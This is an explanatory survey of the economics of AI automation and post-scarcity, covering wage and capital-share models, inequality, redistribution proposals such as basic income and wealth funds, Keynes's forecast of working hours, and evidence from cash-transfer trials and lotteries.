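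AI would also change the economy that planners would have to manage. If a million firms used it to invent products and revise their methods every week, planners' data would go out of date much faster than in Lange's time. Planners who took over the firms would have to do the inventing as well.

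## What would stay scarce and who would own the machines

Economists raise two objections to the hope of post-scarcity. They expect scarcity to move to other things as many goods become cheap, so markets or planners would still have to divide up whatever stayed scarce. Somebody would also have to own the machines, and many economists think full automation could strengthen capitalism by sending nearly all income to owners.

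### A household after a 99% fall in prices

Suppose a household spends 60% of its budget on goods whose prices then fall by 99%, and the other 40% on things whose prices stay the same. A basket that used to cost 100 now costs 40.6, with 0.6 going to the cheaper goods and 40 to the rest. The household's purchasing power is about 2.5 times what it was, and making the cheaper goods free would barely increase it.

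The usual reply is that the household would buy more of what had become cheap instead of keeping to the old basket. Its gain then depends on how well those goods replace the others. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the gain is 4.7-fold, and with an elasticity of 1 it is nearly 16-fold. The old basket also leaves out goods that did not exist before. Nathan Rothschild, perhaps the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that nothing sold at the time could cure, but that a cheap antibiotic probably could have.

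These gains assume that other prices stay the same. If they don't, who benefits depends on which things stay scarce and who sells them. If the remaining 40% is rent on well-located land, and every household spends the money it saves on trying to get a better location, rents rise to about 2.5 times their old level. Households end up buying the same things as before, and landowners collect the whole gain. If the 40% is care for children and the elderly, the extra spending raises carers' pay and attracts workers displaced by machines.

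### Land, energy and attention

Land in general is not very scarce. Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, note in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Robots could make buildings much cheaper, but not everyone can live near the centre of the same city. Natural resources of all kinds earn only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time.

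If growth became explosive, energy would limit it before land did. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach that level in about 300 years at 3% annual growth and in 33 years at 30%. Greater efficiency might not delay this much. O'Neill and colleagues point out that people tend to produce and consume more when production becomes more efficient. They want governments to cap resource use, which would deliberately keep some goods scarce.

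Undivided human attention is limited by people's time, so people cannot, on average, receive more of it than they give. Machines could free many hours for it by taking over other work, but a rich person could get far more than the average only if others got less.

It is uncertain how much people would insist on human attention. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a "human touch". He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked that touch. His argument is convincing for medicine, where parents want a healthy child, but less so for friendship.

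*Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the British economist Fred Hirsch, describes a kind of scarcity that technology cannot remove. He argued that growth can supply more material goods but not more positional ones. A house in the country loses its quiet when everyone builds there, and a degree helps less in getting a job when every applicant has one. If a hundred families compete for ten school places and all double their spending on tutors, there are still ten places. Hirsch expected richer societies to spend more and more on such contests, which leave the average person no better off.

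Status is not in completely fixed supply, though, because people can create new sports, art forms and online communities, each with its own champions. Hirsch's argument is also compatible with post-scarcity in the weak sense, since a family that loses the contest for the best school can still have food, housing and medicine.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, by Anton Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, analyses a simple case in which machines do exactly the same work as people. Suppose output is 100, of which workers earn 70 and the owners of buildings and equipment earn 30. Firms then add machine labour equal to a tenth of the workforce. Under a standard production function, output rises to about 107. The owners of the new machines get 7, the owners of buildings and equipment get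 32, and workers' pay falls to 68.

The owners of buildings and equipment have gained 2 without doing anything. A government could tax that windfall and compensate the workers without discouraging investment, if it could tell old capital from new. Over time, firms would also invest in more buildings and equipment, which would raise wages again. In the simplest version, wages return to their old level while the labour share of income shrinks towards zero.

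Wages can do much worse if automation is fast. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power they require, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages, but investment in machines raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula and parameters to an economy in which some human tasks always remain.

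| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation helps workers up to 9% a year and hurts them beyond that, because investment can no longer keep up. At 12%, output grows by 18% a year and wages by 12%, so workers get richer while their share of income shrinks towards zero. (The March 2024 version of the paper gives a labour share of one in this case, but that contradicts its own growth rates.)

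If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. In Korinek and Suh's main scenario, full automation takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines take over the last task, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. With their parameters, the final wage is a little over a third of the starting wage. In another scenario, machines take over many tasks at once, but many difficult ones remain. Wages also collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

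Korinek and Suh also find that wages would go to infinity along with output in a singularity, if machines automate enough research as well as production, because better technology raises the value of everyone's work. A fixed input such as minerals has the opposite effect. When it accounts for 10% of production and technology stands still, wages peak after about ten years and growth eventually stops, even if some tasks always need people. They did not combine the two effects, so their model cannot show which would be stronger.

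A society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing, but reserving them might be hard to sustain if AI judges proved fairer than human ones. A government could go further and slow automation generally to protect wages. In the main scenario, that policy starts after 14 years, and the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have produced. Giving workers a modest share of that output would be much cheaper, as long as they could rely on the government to keep paying. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a basic income funded by taxes.

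### Restrepo's floor under wages

Restrepo is more hopeful about wages, though not about the labour share. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live entertainment. Continued economic growth requires more bottleneck work but not more supplementary work. As computing power grows without limit, machines come to do all the bottleneck work.

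People can still earn a wage, but no more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. Computing power keeps growing while this limit on wages does not, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers. Eight billion brains, at the high estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second each, come to less than 10²⁸. Restrepo cites a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴ for computers, which would put labour's share of income below one part in 10²⁶.

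Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so employers have to pay at least that much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because workers there start with machines that make them more productive, while people in Restrepo's economy start with no computers. If Korinek and Suh's workers lost all their machines, their output would exactly equal the collapsed wage.

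Restrepo's result therefore guarantees only that workers will not end up poorer than they would be without machines. People whose present wages depend on machines that someone else owns could still end up poorer than they are now. The guarantee also weakens if production needs land, as Restrepo acknowledges, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

Two papers dispute his assumption that machines will be able to do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that one essential physical task always needs people. If that work has a weight of 20% in a standard production function, the people who do it keep earning 20% of all income, however large the economy becomes. The fixed share depends on the choice of function, but even a small remaining bottleneck can be very valuable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the human bottleneck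 is checking the work of AI agents, because unsupervised agents could produce work that looks useful but isn't. This describes AI in 2026 well, but checking is also a task, and the argument needs a reason why machines could never do it reliably.

Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually on the way to full automation if a shortage of computing power holds it back. If the shortage is of algorithms, a single discovery can make a skill replaceable and immediately lower the wages of the people who have it.

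### Capital in the 22nd century

If a large share of income went to owners of capital, incomes would be very unequal because ownership is already so concentrated. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow unless wars, taxes or other shocks interrupt it, since the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools were of little use without more workers to use them, so returns fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated capital. They think Piketty's argument would apply once robots could work without people, since accumulating capital would no longer have these effects.

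They illustrate the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything.

| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| American wealth | 0.75 |
| American holdings of public shares | Above 0.9 |
| Income after full automation (Trammell and Patel's illustration) | 0.95 |

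If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect even greater inequality, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to automated production. About 42% of Americans own no shares. Many of the companies likely to gain most are private, so small investors cannot buy into them.

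The wealth gap would then keep widening. Suppose one family saves 90% of its investment income and another saves 70%. The first family's wealth would double relative to the second's in about 72 years at a 5% return, but in 20 years at a 20% return. A family that spent its fortune could never earn another one by working. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

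The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rise in capital's share of income is much easier to explain than a share that reaches 100%. As long as people and machines remain imperfect substitutes, the share reaches 100% only if investment stays profitable no matter how much capital already exists. Progress in AI also makes last year's machines obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want a 3% return, machines have to earn 33% a year forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

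The extreme outcome does require extreme assumptions. But obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because old machines lose value mainly when new ones do more for the same money, and that improvement helps total capacity grow. Even a capital share of 80% would make ownership the main source of income for the country as a whole.

Albrecht's stronger objection is to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half, investments must earn 10% before tax. Projects that would have earned between 5% and 10% never get built, workers have fewer machines to use, and wages fall. This does serious harm for as long as most people live on wages, which Albrecht thinks could be decades. It matters much less once wages are a tiny part of income, the case Trammell and Patel are writing about. They accept that the tax would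 slow growth and think it worthwhile anyway.

### Ford on lost customers

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, thinks automation could undermine itself before owners get that rich. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and *Rise of the Robots* (2015), he argued that workers are also customers, so as machines replace them, demand for mass-market goods falls and companies have no reason to invest in producing more. Spending by the rich cannot make up for the lost demand, because one billionaire will not buy thousands of cars.

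A small example shows when he would be right. Suppose output is 100. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it, while owners earn 40, spend 20 and invest 20. If machines replace every worker, the whole 100 goes to owners. If owners still spend half of what they earn, they have to invest 50 to keep output at 100. If they keep investing only 20, companies cannot sell everything they make, so they cut production until income falls to 40.

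The reply to Ford is that owners may well invest the 50, or spend more of their income on one another's products. In growth models, investment is assumed to absorb all savings, so a slump of this kind cannot happen. That assumption is reasonable for the long run but a poor guide to a few years in which millions of people lose their wages and investors are unsure who will buy anything.

Ford's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a recession if automation is sudden, but it does little to show that capitalism would collapse. It also gives owners a selfish reason to accept redistribution. O'Neill and colleagues recommend a wealth tax and a basic income partly to keep up demand, and *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) makes a similar case for a basic income or a tax on AGI.

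### Sharing the income or the machines

Proposals for sharing the gains differ mainly in whether they give people money or a lasting claim on the machines.

| Proposal | Source of the money | Possible size | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's fund | Yearly tax of 2.5% on company and land values | $8,000 per adult at 2021 values | Spreads shares if people keep them |
| Public wealth fund | Returns on assets the state owns | About $10,700 per person on Norway's scale | Makes the state a large owner |
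| Universal basic income | Taxes | $12,000 per person, or 13% of American output | None directly |
| Musk's universal high income | Federal cheques, with no tax specified | $50,000 per person, or 55% of output | None |

In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult citizen would get an equal part of the shares and cash. American companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, so the tax would have raised $2 trillion a year, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman expected both values to double in a decade and estimated that each adult would then get $13,500 a year, after allowing for the tax's effect on land prices.

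After 27 years of this, the original shareholders would own only about half of each company. If most people sold their new shares to pay for groceries, however, ownership would gradually return to the richest savers. An advantage of the land tax is that nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it. But a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than those resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at no more than 5% of income.

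With a public wealth fund, people can't sell their stakes, because the state keeps the assets and pays out only the returns. Norway has saved its oil revenue in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or some $350,000 per inhabitant, and a 3% return would give each of them about $10,700 a year. An American fund as large per person would need about $120 trillion, more than the value of all the companies on American stock exchanges. If capital's share of national income rose, the fund's income would automatically rise too. But the state would have to buy shares before investors expected profits from automation, because those expectations would raise share prices. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns, and in 2026 O'Neill and colleagues proposed governing AI as a commons.

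A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Paying $1,000 a month to 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. That is roughly a third of what owners of capital now earn, but it would be only 13% of their income if automation sent all income to them and output were unchanged. Automation would make a basic income easier to afford. But a later government could cut the payments, and recipients would own nothing to fall back on.

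Musk's high income is the same idea on a larger scale. At $50,000 a person, it would cost a fifth of output in an economy 2.8 times as large as today's. The US economy would reach that size in ten years if it grew by 11% a year, or in twenty years at 5%. Both rates are far above the recent average but not explosive, so the payment would not require a singularity. Congress would still have to raise a fifth of output to fund it, a larger share than all federal taxes bring in now.

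In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added a note on another option, a flat tax on consumption that the government returns in equal payments. This would avoid much of Albrecht's objection because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent their money, so the tax would not discourage saving. Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could still tax consumption or land. But nobody would owe consumption tax on an unspent fortune, which could grow forever, so Trammell and Patel still prefer to tax capital progressively, with especially high rates on large inheritances.

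Governments that tax capital also have to stop owners from moving it abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about ten years, and at a return of 100%, this takes less than a year. Robot factories that need no local workers could go almost anywhere, and a tax haven that attracted enough of them might become too powerful for other countries to punish.

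Trammell and Patel think redistribution within countries should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as an incentive to work hard. The danger is that democracy would not last, since owners with robot workers and robot soldiers could ignore everyone else. They reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which AI may spread widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, but that would be a terrible foundation for a political system. People have much safer leverage now, while the economy still needs their work, which is a reason to prefer schemes that give them ownership early over promises to pay them later.

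## What past abundance and cash payments show

Most arguments about life after scarcity are theoretical, but some things are already abundant. Rich countries produce several times as much per person as they did a century ago, some goods cost nothing to copy, and the world's farms produce more food than people need. Trials, dividends and lotteries have also given people money they didn't have to work for.

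### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. That takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought the struggle for subsistence might be over by then, or nearly over, if there were no major wars and no major increase in population.

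Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which people satisfy by feeling superior to others. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, but thought people would soon meet their absolute needs and turn to other things. He suggested the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out the remaining work, since most people would still want something to do. He also dreaded the change. He saw the idle rich of his day as an early example of how everyone else would live, and thought most of them had "failed disastrously" to make good use of their freedom.

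His forecast of output was right, even though neither condition was met. There was a world war and the world's population quadrupled, but output per person is now about seven times its 1929 level in the United States and more than four times in Britain.

Keynes's forecast of working hours was wrong. The average full-time week in the United States had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Another fall of the same size would have brought it to 25 hours by 2030, so his forecast required the decline to speed up somewhat. The decline continued at nearly the old rate until 1970, when the week was just under 39 hours, and then almost stopped.

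Technology would permit a much shorter working week. If Americans worked 15 hours a week instead of about 38 and produced as much per hour as they do now, output per person would be roughly what it was in the early 1970s. Few people today would choose to return to that standard of living, even though few Americans at the time thought of themselves as poor.

One reason is that new goods create new wants. Some of these goods, such as better medicines, meet needs that Keynes would have called absolute, so absolute needs grew along with the means of satisfying them. Competition for status is another possible reason, and it fits his account of relative needs. The two reasons are hard to separate in the data because a bigger house, for example, offers both comfort and status.

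Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s because of inequality, with most of the later productivity gains going to the well-off. This could explain why people on ordinary wages kept working, but not why the well-off, who could most easily have cut their hours, now tend to work longer than the low-paid.

Pay incentives help explain both groups. A higher hourly wage lets people afford more time off, but they also lose more pay for each hour they don't work. The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman found that people work longer in occupations where pay is more unequal, and that long hours improve their later wages and chances of promotion. Employers also pay some costs per worker rather than per hour, such as health insurance in the United States, so they would rather hire one person for 40 hours than two for 20 each.

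Some people like their work, or the company and standing that come with it. Keynes allowed for this but thought three hours of work a day would be enough. Enjoyment explains long hours better among professors than among cleaners. *Revisiting Keynes*, edited by Pecchi and Piga, collects essays by economists who disagree about which explanation matters most.

Differences between countries suggest that institutions strongly affect working hours. German workers average about 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week with holidays included, while Americans average about 1,800, or 35 a week. Germany has more part-time workers, but it also has stronger unions and longer holidays, and the two countries use similar technology. Higher productivity alone is therefore a poor predictor of leisure. These comparisons are less useful for predicting the effects of full automation, because people can choose between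 more income and more free time only if they have a job.

### Goods that cost nothing to copy

Rifkin and Mason expected competition to push the price of such goods to zero and eliminate profit. The encyclopedia business comes closest to their prediction. In 1990, a printed set of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost well over $1,000. Microsoft then sold Encarta, a cheap encyclopedia on disc, and Wikipedia launched a free one in 2001. Microsoft closed Encarta in 2009, and Britannica stopped printing in 2012.

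Wikipedia could replace these products because an encyclopedia can be written in small pieces. Hundreds of thousands of people can each write or correct a little in their spare time, so nobody has to recover a large initial cost. Its licence lets anyone copy the text, which would make it hard for an owner to start charging later. Donations of a little under $200 million a year pay for the servers and staff. But the volunteers need income from elsewhere, so this commons relies on the wage economy.

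Music seemed to be going the same way after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999 and let anyone with an internet connection copy songs for free. American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion that year to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s. By 2024 it had recovered to $17.7 billion, still about a third below the 1999 figure after adjusting for inflation.

Streaming subscriptions produced most of the recovery. A subscriber pays a monthly fee, and each extra song is then free. The price of one more song has therefore fallen to its marginal cost, as the argument implies, but record companies still make a profit because they charge for access to the whole catalogue. They can do this because copyright prevents a rival service from offering the same songs without the companies' permission.

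A free software product can support a profitable one. Google gives phone makers the basic Android operating system for free. It built Android on Linux, another free system, which volunteers and companies develop together. Developers write apps for the phones people already own, and people buy phones that have the apps they want, so a new operating system would struggle to attract either group. Google earns money from its app store and from advertisers who want to reach Android users. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024.

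Music and software companies kept their profits by controlling something scarce that people wanted along with the free good, such as legal rights, a network of users or an audience's attention. Rifkin and Mason's argument fits encyclopedia publishers fairly well. It would fit a whole economy only if most first copies were made by volunteers or funded by governments, and companies ran out of scarce things to sell alongside the free goods.

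### Hunger with enough food

Food is a better test of post-scarcity in the weak sense, because everyone needs it and the world already has enough. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* put the supply at 3,016 kilocalories per person per day in 2023, while an average person needs roughly 2,300 to 2,400. The supply figure includes food that households throw away but excludes animal feed, which uses about 35% of the world's cereals. The UK government also concludes in its food security statistics that the world has enough food to meet its needs.

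Even so, about 645 million people went hungry in 2025, according to FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). If each of them lacked 300 kilocalories a day, the total shortfall would be less than 1% of the world's food supply. Hunger also persists in regions where the average supply is adequate. Africa's supply is 2,556 kilocalories per person a day, but a fifth of Africans are hungry.

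The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about famine in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, although by his figures Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime inflation had raised the price of rice far above what rural labourers earned. Other researchers think Sen relied on poor harvest data and underestimated the shortage. But even in a real shortage, the people who starve are usually those who can't afford the food that is left.

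Recent figures show some progress. UNICEF (2026) reports that the hungry share of the world's population fell from 8.6% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2025. The number of people who cannot afford a healthy diet fell from 2.97 billion in 2021 to 2.69 billion in 2025, even though the diet became more expensive. War could slow this progress by raising energy and fertiliser prices. The UN agencies expect 510 to 520 million people to be hungry in 2030 with the conflict in the Middle East, compared with 503 million without it.

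Processing, transport and other steps after food leaves the farm account for 70% to 75% of what consumers pay for it, and automation could make many of those steps cheaper. But cheaper food helps only people who have some money, and after full automation most people would need an income that did not come from wages.

### Income without work

Economists have studied what people do when they receive an income that does not depend on whether they work, such as the payments in the table.

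| | Recipients | Payment | Comparison | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch trial | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 with low or modest incomes, in Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar adults who got $50 a month | 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
| Alaska's dividend | Nearly all residents, since 1982 | Mostly $1,000 to $2,000 a year since 1996 | A weighted average of other states | No fall in employment, more part-time work |
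| American lotteries | Winners traced in administrative records | Prizes of various sizes | Earnings before and after the win | About 50 cents less earned per extra dollar of income |

OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments for the OpenResearch trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Sam Altman wanted the evidence because he thought people might need a basic income if they lost their jobs to AI. The payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023 and raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

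Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients' partners also worked less. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. Recipients spent most of the time this freed on leisure, and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or looking for work. They became more interested in starting a business, but did not start significantly more of them.

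The money didn't help them find better jobs either. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about pay, conditions and security, and could rule out even small improvements. Most of the fall in hours came from people leaving a job or staying out of one for longer. Many had little control over their hours, since 44% of those employed at the start wanted to work more or less than they did.

Employment fell by 2.3 percentage points in the surveys but by 6.6 points in employers' reports to the state, which miss some informal work. The preferred estimate, published in January 2026, combines the two sources and puts the drop at 4.1 points. An earlier version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* put it at 2.0 points. By any of these estimates, most people who had jobs kept working.

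Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second. They may have become used to the money. The extra $1,000 a month may also have been unusually valuable in the first year, during the worst disruption of the pandemic. Recipients knew throughout that the payments would end.

Smaller trials have, on average, shown a different effect on employment. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than most of these because it paid more in total than the other trials Vivalt and colleagues compare it with, 96% of participants answered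 its final survey, and researchers could check their answers against employers' records.

Alaska's dividend comes from a state fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. Since nearly every resident receives it, no group within Alaska can serve as a comparison. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) combined other states into a "synthetic" Alaska that resembled the real one before the payments began. Employment afterwards was almost the same in both. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, although some of the additional part-time workers may have been people who had just started working rather than people who had cut their hours.

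Earlier lottery research implied that a payment of this size should reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaskans spent the money locally and so created jobs. Past studies of local spending imply that this would raise employment by about 1 point. Jones and Marinescu also find signs of reduced work in industries that sell outside the state, but almost none in those that serve local customers. This fits their explanation, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

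There is less evidence on whether the dividend made Alaskans happier. In a 2017 survey, 40% said it had made quite a bit or a great deal of difference to their lives, and 20% said it had made none. Most (55%) said it had no effect on their willingness to work, while 21% reported a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

Lottery winners reduced their earnings by more. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) found in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* that an extra dollar of unearned income reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also paid 10 cents less in tax on its earnings, so it could spend 60 cents more. Richer households reduced their earnings by more than poorer ones, and Vivalt and colleagues found the same pattern in their trial.

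Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. The gains in the American trial may have faded because three years of payments, unlike a large prize, do not provide lasting security.

### From a payment to an economy without jobs

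People who work slightly less when they receive a modest payment could work much less if the payment were large. Musk's proposed high income, at $50,000 a person, would give a household of three $150,000 a year. If the household still earned 28 cents less for each dollar it received, its earnings would fall by $42,000. The average household in the trial's control group had an income of about $48,000 from all sources. The $150,000 payment is thirteen times as large as the one in the trial, so this calculation is not a forecast. But it does show that the trial is not enough to conclude that people would keep working if they received a high income. People stopping work would not reduce output in a fully automated economy, but it would be a serious problem before the economy reached that point.

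The trials also don't change prices or wages. The Becker Friedman Institute explains that a lottery win is useful to researchers because it changes one household's income while its surroundings stay the same. A national payment would change rents, wages and taxes. Alaska's dividend comes closer to a test of the whole economy, but it is only a few percent of the average income, and much of the money comes from investments outside the state. A country that funded payments by taxing its own residents would not get the same boost to spending.

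The people in these studies who stopped working did so by choice, in a society where most adults had jobs, and they could usually look for another one. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied involuntary unemployment in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. This resembles what Keynes feared, except that the villagers were also poor. Many retired people live contentedly without jobs, but they have pensions and a recognised place in society. Neither case shows how people would live if they had plenty of money and nobody around them had ever needed to work.

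The studies give little information about political power either. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Alaska's governor halved the dividend to about $1,000. Most Alaskans could absorb the cut because they had other income, but people living entirely on such a payment could not have done so.
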